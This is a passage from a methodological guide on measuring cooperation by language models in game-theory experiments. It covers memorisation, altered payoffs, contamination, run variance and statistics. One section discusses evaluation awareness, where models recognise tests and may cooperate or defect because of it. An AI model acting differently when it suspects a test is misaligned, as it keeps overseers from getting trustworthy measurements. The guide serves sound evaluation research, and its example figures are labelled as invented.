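A model that answers correctly may still have defected for reasons other than memory. It may favor the label or position of the defecting option, which the experimenter can check by swapping the options' labels and order. It may also defect to beat its partner. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, found that models often did this, even when it left both players worse off.

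The altered payoffs don't reward trying to beat the other player, because both players always score the same. But a player who cares only about winning would then be indifferent and might defect anyway. Lowering the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 1 fixes this. A lone cooperator then gets 2 and a lone defector gets 1, so cooperating is better both for a player who wants points and for one who wants to win.

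To find out whether the famous name matters, the experimenter can run both sets of payoffs with and without it. These defection rates are invented:

| Wording | Standard payoffs | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| "Prisoner's dilemma", "cooperate", "defect" | 70% | 40% |
| Neutral story, "X", "Y" | 65% | 5% |

With the neutral wording, this model reads the altered table well enough that it almost stops defecting. With the famous wording, it still defects 40% of the time, so the wording accounts for about 35 percentage points of defection. If it had defected 40% of the time with both, the wording would not be the cause.

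A model that always cooperates would pass this test even if it ignored the payoffs. The experimenter can detect this by swapping the names of the two actions in the altered game, so that "defect" is better for both players. A model that still chooses "cooperate" is responding to the action's name rather than its payoffs.

These tests are easiest to interpret in a single round, because in a repeated game a player may defect to punish its partner even when defecting lowers its own score. But a repeated game can test whether a model follows famous advice, such as tit-for-tat, where it does badly. Over ten rounds of the altered game against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat earns 2 + 9 × 1 = 11 points, while always cooperating earns 20.

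### What altered games have shown

There is little direct evidence from familiar and altered versions of the same social dilemma. Bin Tareaf's study comes closest, but it used twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

In one version of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earned more points than defecting. Three of the ten models that could be compared still defected in the final round. The clearest case was Qwen3-32B, which never defected in the first nine rounds but did so in 32% of final rounds. It had nothing to punish, and defecting lowered its score. Defecting at the end is standard advice for the ordinary game, so the model may well have followed a remembered rule.

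He also changed the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants the most points should reject anything below 40. Only offers between roughly 30 and 40 can distinguish such a responder from one that behaves as people usually do. Most models never made such offers to copies of themselves, so Bin Tareaf gave every model a fixed set of offers, including 33 and 37.

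Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40, which looks more like a failure to use the payoffs than reliance on memory.

Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorised threshold. However, the model had no clear threshold in the ordinary ultimatum game, where a memorised one should have been easiest to see. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, generosity could also explain why the model accepted these offers, since accepting 33 gives the responder 7 points less than rejecting it but gives the proposer 67.

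In his naming game, every one of the first twenty pairs in five models agreed on the first of the ten names listed. He initially concluded that the models were retrieving a known result. But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the software counted unreadable replies as the first name. When he shuffled the list for each agent and replaced unreadable replies with a random name, the five models still agreed, but took 75 to 129 interactions rather than 50, the minimum for the software to register agreement. Anyone who suspects recall should first check whether name order or the handling of unreadable replies explains the result.

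### Use games that nobody has played

When researchers repeat a human experiment with a language model, the model may already have read the results. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried to address this by adding games that people had never played. In the original experiment, more than 500 people played 121 one-shot games. Players always received 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while the payoffs for a lone cooperator and a lone defector varied. The researchers had three small open-weight models play these games, then widened the range of payoffs to add 320 new games.

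In the original games, Llama-3.1-8B's cooperation rates correlated with people's at 0.89, while Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the predictions of game theory. The researchers publicly registered their predictions for the new games so that a later experiment with people can test them. Until someone runs that experiment, it is unknown whether people would play the new games as Llama does.

A model can't have memorised the results of games that nobody has played, but it can apply a rule from familiar games to new ones. In both the familiar and the new games, Llama cooperated most when a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as a lone defector. The new games don't show whether it learned this rule from published studies or in some other way.

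The method also gave the researchers some freedom to make the models look human. Llama's choices were almost random when it had to answer immediately, and resembled human choices only after the researchers guided its reasoning and filtered out illogical answers. The researchers also avoided words like "opponent" and "cooperate", which seemed to prompt the models to recite familiar scenarios. These changes may be sensible, but for a fair comparison, researchers need to settle on them before checking how closely the models match people.

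*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about unfamiliar opponents. Models did well in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against opponents they could not have met before, which the paper takes as evidence of reasoning. But a model could also do well by applying tit-for-tat, a famous strategy that works against many unfamiliar opponents. In their written explanations, the models sometimes estimated probabilities and adjusted to an opponent, which is better evidence of reasoning, though not conclusive.

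A program can generate new games cheaply by drawing four different numbers and arranging them in two ways. Here is an example with 47, 31, 18 and 6:

| Outcome for the player | Dilemma | Cooperation always better |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 31 | 47 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 6 | 31 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 47 | 18 |
| Both defect | 18 | 6 |

Both games use the same numbers, so the size of the numbers can't explain a change in behaviour between them. A model that chooses based on the payoffs should always cooperate in the right-hand version, whether the goal is to maximise its own points, maximise the group's total or finish ahead. Newly written stories can also make the games look less familiar, but someone has to check that each story still has the intended payoffs.

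### Compare training dates and keep some tests private

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes several ways to detect leakage in ordinary benchmarks. The most direct is to search the training data for the benchmark, but outsiders rarely have that data. Another is to compare how the model handles material published before and after its training cut-off, the date of its newest training text.

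Dates can't reveal whether a model knows the prisoner's dilemma, because people have written about it since the 1950s. They can help with a recent benchmark. Suppose an experimenter writes 200 scenarios, publishes a random half and keeps the other half private. An older model's training ended before publication and a newer model's ended after it. These cooperation rates are invented:

| Model | Published scenarios | Private scenarios | Difference |
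|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| Newer | 70% | 58% | 12 points |

The older model can't have seen either half, so its 2-point difference comes from chance or from slight differences between the scenarios. Subtracting it from the newer model's difference gives an estimated leakage effect of 10 points. The newer model is also 5 points more cooperative on the private scenarios, which leakage of the published half probably can't explain. Comparing the two models only on the published scenarios would have mixed these effects.

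A private set only works while it stays private. Cheng and colleagues mention encryption, restricted access and regular replacement of test items. Sending private scenarios to a company's model also shows them to that company, so the experimenter needs to check whether the company may keep them or train on them. Even if the scenarios stay private, the model may still recognise the game they contain.

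### Recognising a test without having seen it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This is separate from leakage, because a model can suspect it is being tested even when the test is unpublished. Payoff tables, labels like "Player 1" and unusually tidy numbers are strong hints of a test. A model that notices them may cooperate because it expects the experimenter to approve, or defect because no real person will lose anything.

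The September 2026 update of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) measures something close to this. The researchers collected 576 simulated social experiments and gave the available instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models correctly inferred what the experiment was about in 65.2% of cases overall, 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas, and 91% for public goods and shared-resource games.

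These figures show that models can work out an experiment's purpose when asked, but not that they think about it while playing or that it changes what they do. An earlier pilot with older models found a rate of 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers, so the rise may partly reflect a different set of experiments.

The researchers also tried to measure the effect on behaviour by repeating an experiment on social balance, a theory about which patterns of friends and enemies are stable in a group of three. When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, 60.7% of the groups ended in a balanced pattern, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, only 34.4% of the groups ended in a balanced pattern.

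Citing the theory is good evidence that the agents recognised the experiment. The drop is weaker evidence that recognition caused the balance, because the new version also made it harder to know who was whose friend. An agent trying to achieve balance might have failed without that information.

Cooperation tests have the same problem. Making a game more realistic may hide the test, but it can also change the payoffs, the information available to the players or the difficulty. Asking the model during the game whether it suspects a test may make it suspect one. Its written reasoning can show that it recognised the test, but a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised one.

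A better approach is to vary the cues while keeping the payoffs and information the same. The prompt could call the exercise a simulation in one version, leave that out in another, and present the decision as part of an ordinary work task in a third. After each game, the experimenter could ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, how likely it is that the situation was a test, so that the question can't affect play. If the work version lowers suspicion and cooperation falls with it, awareness of being tested probably raised the original score. If suspicion stays equally high in all three versions, the experiment can't show how the model would behave when it believes the stakes are real.

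## Repeat the runs and count the right unit

A 10-point gap between two models, two wordings or two payoff scales could be due entirely to variation between runs of the same model in the same configuration. To find out, an experimenter has to repeat the runs and correctly count how many independent results they contain.

### Where the randomness comes from

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using numbers that look random but are fully determined by a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the same seed gives the same output only if the model, the text it receives, the sampling method and the numerical computation are also identical. The paper sorts the sources of variation in AI agents into layers, and most of these layers have a counterpart in cooperation tests.

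| Source of variation | Example in a cooperation test | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Word sampling | A model that cooperates with 60% probability does so in one run and not in the next | Yes, if everything else is identical |
| The experimenter's own draws | Who meets whom, who moves first, whether a disaster strikes | Yes |
| The provider's hardware | Rounding errors depend on what else the machine is processing | Usually not |
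| The model version | The provider updates the model without changing its name | No |
| Retries and time limits | A slow reply triggers a second request, which brings a different move | Only partly |
| Outside information | An agent looks up a price that has since changed | No, but a recorded copy does |

Hardware matters because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the batch can change the order of a request's additions.

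At temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, such a tiny error matters only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. But one different token changes the text that follows, and in a game it may change a move and then the partner's reply. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated temperature-zero runs of the same tests in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages. It also notes that OpenAI offers a seed setting and returns a "fingerprint" of its system with each reply. Saving the fingerprints helps an experimenter notice if the system changed during a study.

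Above temperature zero, rounding errors add a little to the randomness of sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any on those near 0 or 1. They therefore most affect a model that is about equally likely to cooperate or defect. The models in that study had similar amounts of this noise, so it probably doesn't explain why one model scores higher than another.

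### Temperature zero does not replace repeated runs

In the collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues sent a seed with every request, but the service did not guarantee that identical requests would return identical text. They counted two games as the same only if all six players made the same choice in all ten rounds. Ten games produced an average of 5.5 distinct records at temperature zero and 6.6 at temperature 0.7, whereas a fully repeatable service would have produced one.

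Nearly all of Gemini's players paid 2 units in every round, so its runs could hardly differ from one another. Some other models must therefore have varied more than the average suggests. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation or change the result, and average payments stayed within half a unit of those at 0.7.

People who run a downloaded model on their own machine can often reproduce a run exactly. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran four Llama and Qwen models locally in 50-round games, and the temperature-zero runs repeated move for move.

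A result that repeats exactly at temperature zero can still be unrepresentative of how a model behaves at other temperatures. When the researchers renamed the actions in the prisoner's dilemma Circle and Square, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round at temperature zero but 47% of the time on average at temperature 0.7. In one of their randomly generated dilemmas, it cooperated 98% of the time at temperature zero and 1% at 0.7. In both games, a single run at temperature zero would have made the model look like a dependable cooperator.

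It is therefore better to use the temperature at which people will actually run the model, make several runs and save every transcript, because the transcripts may be impossible to reproduce. Seeds are most useful for the random choices that the experimenter's own software makes, such as pairings and turn order. These should vary between runs, but every model should get the same set so that none has an easier test. Sharing a seed for word sampling doesn't have this benefit, because two models assign different probabilities to the next token, so the same random number can make one cooperate and the other defect.

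Experimenters with their own hardware can also measure its effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) repeated temperature-zero tests under all 12 combinations of two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. A smaller study can at least divide each model's runs evenly among its machines.

### Rounds and players are not separate evidence

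Suppose two players play a ten-round game, each always copying the other's last move. They cooperate in every round if both start by cooperating, and in none if both start by defecting. The game contains 20 decisions, but the two opening moves determine the other 18. Real models don't follow such a strict rule, but they also react to earlier moves, so one chance defection can affect every later round.

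Players in the same game are linked too, because they see the same history and respond to one another. Huynh and colleagues recorded 187,000 decisions but used the 3,950 games as their units of analysis. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos likewise counted runs rather than individual rounds, because the rounds of a game depend on each other and behaviour drifts as the game goes on.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

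1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of decisions per run and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions in the same run. If decisions in a run are no more alike than decisions from different runs, *ρ* is 0. If they are all identical, *ρ* is 1. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information.

If five runs of ten rounds have one decision per round and a correlation of 0.6 between decisions in the same run, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The 50 decisions therefore carry about as much information as eight independent ones. At a cooperation rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 35 percentage points either way, compared with 14 for 50 independent decisions.

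Longer games add little information. Five runs of 100 rounds each would produce 500 decisions, but these would still be worth only about eight independent decisions. Ten runs of ten rounds each would be worth nearly 16, twice as many as five runs of that length.

The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that any two decisions in a run are equally similar, but decisions in neighbouring rounds are usually more alike than those in distant rounds. The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its cooperation rate, and analyse those numbers. Five runs then give five data points, however many rounds and players they contain. In a simulation with generations, such as the donor game, all the generations in a run count as one unit because each learns from the one before.

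An experiment can have many players but few runs. For one of its main comparisons, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* plotted a single run in which 625 players each had four neighbours. Players far apart in such a network influence each other very little, so the run contains much more information than a game with six players. But the run's error bars can't show whether a second run would have settled at the same level of cooperation.

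Time steps can be mistaken for runs in the same way. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulated 80 linked agents under persuasion campaigns written by a language model. It reports a cooperation rate of 0.770 ± 0.049 when rules restricted the campaigns and 0.873 ± 0.034 when they were unrestricted. The ± values are standard deviations over the last 15 time steps. A new campaign started only every ten steps, so those 15 steps include just one or two new campaigns, and each campaign's effect faded gradually. The standard deviations measure how much cooperation fluctuated late in a simulation, which may be more or less than how much it varies between simulations.

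Sometimes the right unit is larger than a run. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents that negotiate on a person's behalf. The test set combines each of 205 situations with seven tactics by the other side, making 1,435 scenarios. The seven versions of a situation share the same underlying numbers, so Liu calculated the margins of error by treating each situation as one unit. Each model played each scenario once, which is enough for an overall average but can't show how reliably a model handles any particular negotiation.

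### What five runs can show

In the donor game, three of five Claude societies built up cooperation and none of the five GPT-4o societies did. Three successes in five is a rate of 60%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 15% to 95%. At a true success rate of 15%, three or more successes in five runs would still happen about one time in 40. The interval narrows slowly as runs are added:

| Successes | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
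|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% |

Fisher's exact test compares two success rates by calculating how often chance alone would divide the successes at least as unevenly as observed. If the model made no difference, Claude would get all three successes among the ten runs one time in 12, and so would GPT-4o. The two-sided *p*-value is the sum of these two probabilities, about 0.17, so this result alone is weak evidence that the models' success rates differ.

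Reducing each run to success or failure also throws information away. These cooperation rates are invented:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 58% | 62% | 66% | 71% |
| B | 27% | 31% | 38% | 44% | 49% |

If success means cooperating at least 60% of the time, A succeeds three times and B never, so *p* is 0.17 again. But A cooperated more in every run than B did in any run. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses the order of the results, gives *p* = 2/252, or 0.008, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways and only two of these separate the groups completely.

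With five runs a side, the smallest *p*-value that the test can give is about 0.008. A study of six models has 15 pairs to compare, and the Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, requires a *p*-value below 0.05/15, or about 0.003. No pair could pass, even if one model cooperated in every round and the other never did. Holm's method is less strict overall, but its first step has the same limit, so no pair could pass that either. Methods that control the share of false findings are more lenient, and pairs could pass if at least three of the 15 reached 0.008. With six runs a side, the smallest possible *p*-value falls to 0.002, which is below the Bonferroni limit.

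A success rate can also hide how close a group came to the target. Qwen's success rate in the collective-risk game was 2%, for example, but its groups stopped just one round early. Across all five models, 121 self-play games with a positive risk missed the target, and in every one the group had kept up with the fair-share pace through round nine. Reporting the amount paid next to the success rate lets readers distinguish a group that stopped one payment short from one that paid nothing.

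### How many runs to make

The number depends on how much runs vary and how small a difference the experimenter wants to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²/*d*² ≈ 15.7 × *s*²/*d*²

runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the difference. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a difference of 10 percentage points (0.10), *n* is 15.7 × 4, or about 63. The table gives the runs needed per model in other cases.

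| Standard deviation between runs | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 252 | 63 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 1,005 | 252 | 63 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when the number is very small, so the 4 should be about 6. With five runs per model and a standard deviation of 0.20, a difference must be about 40 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

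Scoring each run as a success or failure increases the number of runs needed. Suppose two models have average cooperation rates of 50% and 60%, and each model's rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Detecting the difference takes 63 runs per model if we compare the rates directly. It takes about 100 if we count a run as a success when its rate is above 55%, and about 185 if the threshold is 80%.

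At the prices Han and colleagues paid for ten-round games with immediate answers, 63 runs would cost between 12 cents and about $2 per model. But more runs with one prompt reduce the uncertainty only for that prompt, so some of the budget has to go to other wordings.

### Let a pilot set the number

Results vary more between runs in some conditions than in others, so each condition needs its own standard deviation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated each self-play condition 15 times for Llama-3-8B and 10 times for three larger models. They measured how far play was from the equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. A score of 0 means both players always defected, and 2 means both always cooperated. The model gave only its choice in the direct version and reasoned before choosing in the other two, either step by step or privately. The table shows the average score and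 standard deviation across runs.

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |
| Step by step | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.44 ± 0.75 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Private reasoning | 0.43 ± 0.10 | 0.93 ± 0.55 | 0.84 ± 0.94 | 1.34 ± 0.54 |

The direct and private-reasoning versions differ only in their instruction about reasoning. In the direct version, the gap between Llama-3-8B and the other models is so large and consistent that ten runs are plenty. With private reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B has a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 2, or 0.47 on a scale of 1. Detecting a 10-point difference (0.1 on a scale of 1) between two models that vary this much would take about 350 runs of each.

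A pilot of about ten runs per model and condition gives only a rough first estimate of the spread. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.20, the true value could reasonably be between 0.14 and 0.37 when the results are roughly bell-shaped. Detecting a 10-point difference could then take between 30 and 210 runs, so planning for more than the 63 calculated from the pilot is sensible. Models that vary more should get more runs. If one has four times the standard deviation of the other, giving it four times as many runs makes the best use of the budget.

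The experimenter should set the number of runs before the main runs start, based only on the spread of the pilot results and not on the gap they show between the models. Someone who tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points during the main runs and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05 will find a false difference about 14% of the time, not 5%.

A model that behaves the same way in ten runs may behave differently in another. If all ten runs show full cooperation, the exact 95% confidence interval for the chance that a run departs from it is 0% to 31%.

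### When runs end at one extreme or the other

Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.84 ± 0.94 over ten runs, but almost none of those runs scored near 0.84. On a scale from 0 to 2, ten runs with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 1.04, and they come close to it only if nearly all of them score near 0 or 2. A standard deviation of 0.94 means that at most two of the runs scored between 0.5 and 1.5. Six runs of constant defection (0) and four of constant cooperation (2) would give a similar result, 0.80 ± 1.03.

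Llama-3-70B has almost the same average (0.93) but a standard deviation of 0.55, so most of its runs must have ended somewhere in between. Someone who deployed the two models would see very different behaviour despite the similar averages. Llama-3-70B would often be a mediocre partner, while Qwen2.5-32B would be excellent in some games and hopeless in others.

Outcomes in repeated games often form two clusters, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both sustain themselves. Rewarding cooperation keeps players cooperating after a good start, and punishing defection keeps them defecting after a bad one. A plot with one dot per run shows whether this has happened. If there are two clear clusters, the report should give the share of runs in each, with an exact confidence interval, and the average within each. Runs can then fairly be summarized as successes or failures, since few fall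 in between.

The bootstrap, a resampling method, gives a margin of error without assuming that the results follow a bell curve. From ten runs, the software draws ten at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It averages those ten, repeats the whole process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

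To compute a confidence interval by resampling, the software has to draw whole runs. Suppose a model plays ten 50-round runs, with one decision per round, and cooperates in every round of four runs and defects in every round of the other six. Resampling whole runs gives an interval of about 10% to 70% around the 40% average. Resampling the 500 decisions as if they were independent gives 36% to 44%, which is far too narrow, because another run would probably score either 0% or 100%.

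Huynh and colleagues resampled whole games. When a self-play average covered several risk levels, they resampled the games separately within each level, so that every level kept its share of the total. They also warn that an interval with no width doesn't show that the model always plays the same way. The interval has no width whenever all the games in a condition are identical, because every resample is then identical too.

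Resampling can't produce an outcome that never occurred in the original runs. If each run has a 10% chance of ending in collapse, a set of ten runs will include no collapses 35% of the time, and the resampled interval won't reflect that risk. If the chance is 5%, the experimenter needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

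## Analyse the results and decide what may be claimed

The finished runs give a table of cooperation rates, with a row for each model, a column for each wording and several runs in each cell. If model A's cooperation rate is 15 percentage points higher than model B's, the gap may come from the models, the particular wordings or chance. A simple equation shows how much to allow for each.

### What goes into one score

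The cooperation rate in a single run can be written as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + wording effect + model-by-wording effect + run noise

| Part | Meaning | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | The average over all models and all reasonable wordings | 60 |
| Model effect | How far this model's own average lies from the overall average | +10 |
| Wording effect | How much this wording raises or lowers every model alike | +5 |
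| Model-by-wording effect | How much more or less this wording moves this model than it moves the others | −8 |
| Run noise | How far this run lies from the average of many runs of the same model and wording | +12 |

The model in this run cooperated 79% of the time.

Comparing two models means estimating the difference between their model effects. If both models play the same wordings, the wording effect cancels when we subtract one model's score from the other's. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison for ordinary benchmarks. The model-by-wording effect doesn't cancel, and repeating the same wording doesn't reduce it.

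Effects of this kind can be large in cooperation games. In Han and colleagues' payoff-scaling experiment, the model-by-scale effect accounted for three times as much of the variance as the scale effect shared by all the models.

### One wording or ten

Suppose models A and B both play each of *W* wordings *R* times. Subtracting B's average from A's removes the overall average and the wording effects. This leaves the difference between the model effects, which we want to know, plus error from the model-by-wording effects and the run noise.

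Averaging *W* independent values divides their variance by *W*. Each model's average therefore has an error variance of (model-by-wording variance / *W*) + (run variance / (*W* × *R*)). When we subtract two independent averages, their variances add, so

variance of the difference = 2 × (model-by-wording variance / *W* + run variance / (*W* × *R*)).

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one.

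This example assumes a standard deviation of 0.12 for the model-by-wording effect and 0.20 for run noise, with a budget of 50 runs per model. With a single wording, the variance of the difference between two models is 2 × (0.0144 + 0.04/50) = 0.0304, and the standard error is 0.174. With ten wordings and five runs of each, the variance is 2 × (0.00144 + 0.0008) = 0.00448, and the standard error is 0.067. The last column shows the 95% interval around a measured difference of 15 points.

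| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error | Interval in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.174 | −19 to +49 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.126 | −10 to +40 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.086 | −2 to +32 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.067 | +2 to +28 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.047 | +6 to +24 |

With one wording, the data are compatible with model B being more cooperative by 19 points. More runs would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would lower the standard error only to 0.170.

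An experimenter who tested one wording and considered only run noise would get a standard error of 4 points and an interval from 7 to 23 points. That interval is correct for a claim about that wording, but far too narrow for a claim about the models under other wordings.

Spreading a fixed number of runs over more wordings never raises the standard error, but someone has to write and check each paraphrase. One run per wording is too few to separate the model-by-wording effect from run noise.

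In practice, nobody knows the two standard deviations in advance. The easiest solution is to calculate A's lead separately for each wording and treat these differences as the data. Here are ten invented ones, in percentage points:

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead | 45 | −18 | 22 | 37 | 4 | 18 | −19 | 32 | 9 | 20 |

The ten differences, one per wording, average 15 points with a standard deviation of 21.5, so the standard error is 21.5/√10, or 6.8 points. The standard deviation is estimated from only ten values, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96 and runs from −0.4 to +30.4 points. This interval just includes zero, so ten wordings are borderline for a gap of this size. Twenty wordings with five runs each would typically give an interval of about 5 to 25 points.

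This method doesn't require both models to be equally sensitive to wording, but the wordings tested must be a fair sample of those the claim covers.

### Partners, payoffs and games

The same reasoning applies to everything else that affects the models differently. If some partners bring out more cooperation in A and others in B, there is a model-by-partner effect, and its influence on the comparison shrinks only if the experimenter adds more kinds of partner. A study with ten wordings but one game still has the whole model-by-game effect in its results. With two or three games, it is usually better to report each one separately, because so few games can't represent social dilemmas in general.

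In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats the questions and wordings in ordinary evaluations as samples from a larger set, and models and temperature as deliberate choices. In his safety and political ideology data, standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and of judging model were 53% to 70% too small.

However, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the safety data, while the choice of the model that judged the answers accounted for 43.8%. In a test of multiple-choice questions, all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot to find out which factors matter before spending the main budget.

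Run noise also differs between tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models for uses for plastic bottles, and variation between repeated answers to the same prompt made up 11% to 34% of the total variance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) studied programming tests and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same problem. Five attempts at one problem therefore contain about as much information as 1.0 to 1.5 attempts at different problems.

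### How stable is the order?

With more than two models, readers also want to know whether the ranking changes with the wording. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. It is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, so if only one pair changes order, tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

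The experimenter can calculate this for each pair of wordings. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent creatures from other planets, does so for its original prompt and five rewordings, a total of 15 pairs. It uses Spearman's correlation, a similar measure based on ranks.

How stable a ranking is can depend on the task, even when the models stay the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used another language model to grade four models and tested five wordings of the grading prompt. For answers to reading questions, tau was only 0.18, and one model ranked anywhere from first to fourth. For conversations, the ranking was the same with all five wordings.

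*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions changed accuracy but largely preserved the order of 34 models. This is good evidence that some rankings survive rewording, but a high correlation is easier to get when some models are much better than others. If 30 models swapped places in neighbouring pairs (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), Kendall's tau would still be 0.93, even though every model had changed rank and there was a new winner. Counting how often each pair of models reverses order, as well as calculating tau, would reveal these changes.

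Another option is to give each model a range of ranks. If one of five models is clearly worse than one other and clearly better than two, it ranks second or third. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculates such ranges for five models at different prompt lengths. Beyond about 1,127 tokens, every model's range was first to fifth, so the data no longer supported any ranking.

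### Many comparisons and claims of no difference

Testing every pair of models will turn up some false differences unless the experimenter corrects for the number of tests. Holm's method sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its limit. If three tests give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three pass. The Bonferroni correction uses 0.017 as the limit for every test, so only the first would pass.

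The result of a correction for multiple tests depends on which tests are grouped together in a family. Ye and colleagues applied Holm's method separately for each model, each type of change to the prompt and each outcome. Their prisoner's dilemma results contain 96 pairwise tests in 24 such families. If no change had any effect, they could still expect about one family (24 × 0.05 = 1.2) to contain a false finding. This is a reason for caution about the smallest effects, though not about a drop of 75 points. They also state that they didn't adjust their intervals for how play between copies changes an effect.

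A difference that isn't statistically significant is not evidence that two models are equally cooperative. To claim that they are, the experimenter has to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example anything under 5 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. Our ten-wording design can't show this, because its interval extends about 13 points on either side of the estimate.

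*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such limits with two checks. It compares a model with itself, which should show no difference, and tests a known change, which the method should detect. A cooperation study could compare two sets of runs from one model and then add a player programmed to cooperate 10 points less.

### Fix the analysis before seeing the results

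An experimenter who tries enough prompt wordings, measures and ways of handling unreadable replies can often find a combination that puts a favourite model first. This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The usual remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data.

Preregistration works less well for language models, because a researcher can privately run the experiment many times before registering it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the next suitable model released. They tested 11 prompts and settings on tasks with a known answer, such as estimating the share of peer reviews from 2020 that were written by a machine. That share should be zero, because the public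 had no tools for this at the time.

Seven combinations of task and setting produced a false effect on the latest existing model, but only one did so again on the next model, Grok 4.20. Across 20 models, the procedure would have stopped 73.9% of the false effects in the review task and 72.7% in a task about calories. The calorie figure is less impressive than it looks, because chance alone could stop most false effects from appearing again. A result in that task counted as false if a model picked the second of two days in at least 53 of 100 pairs, and a model that answered at random would fall short of that 69% of the time.

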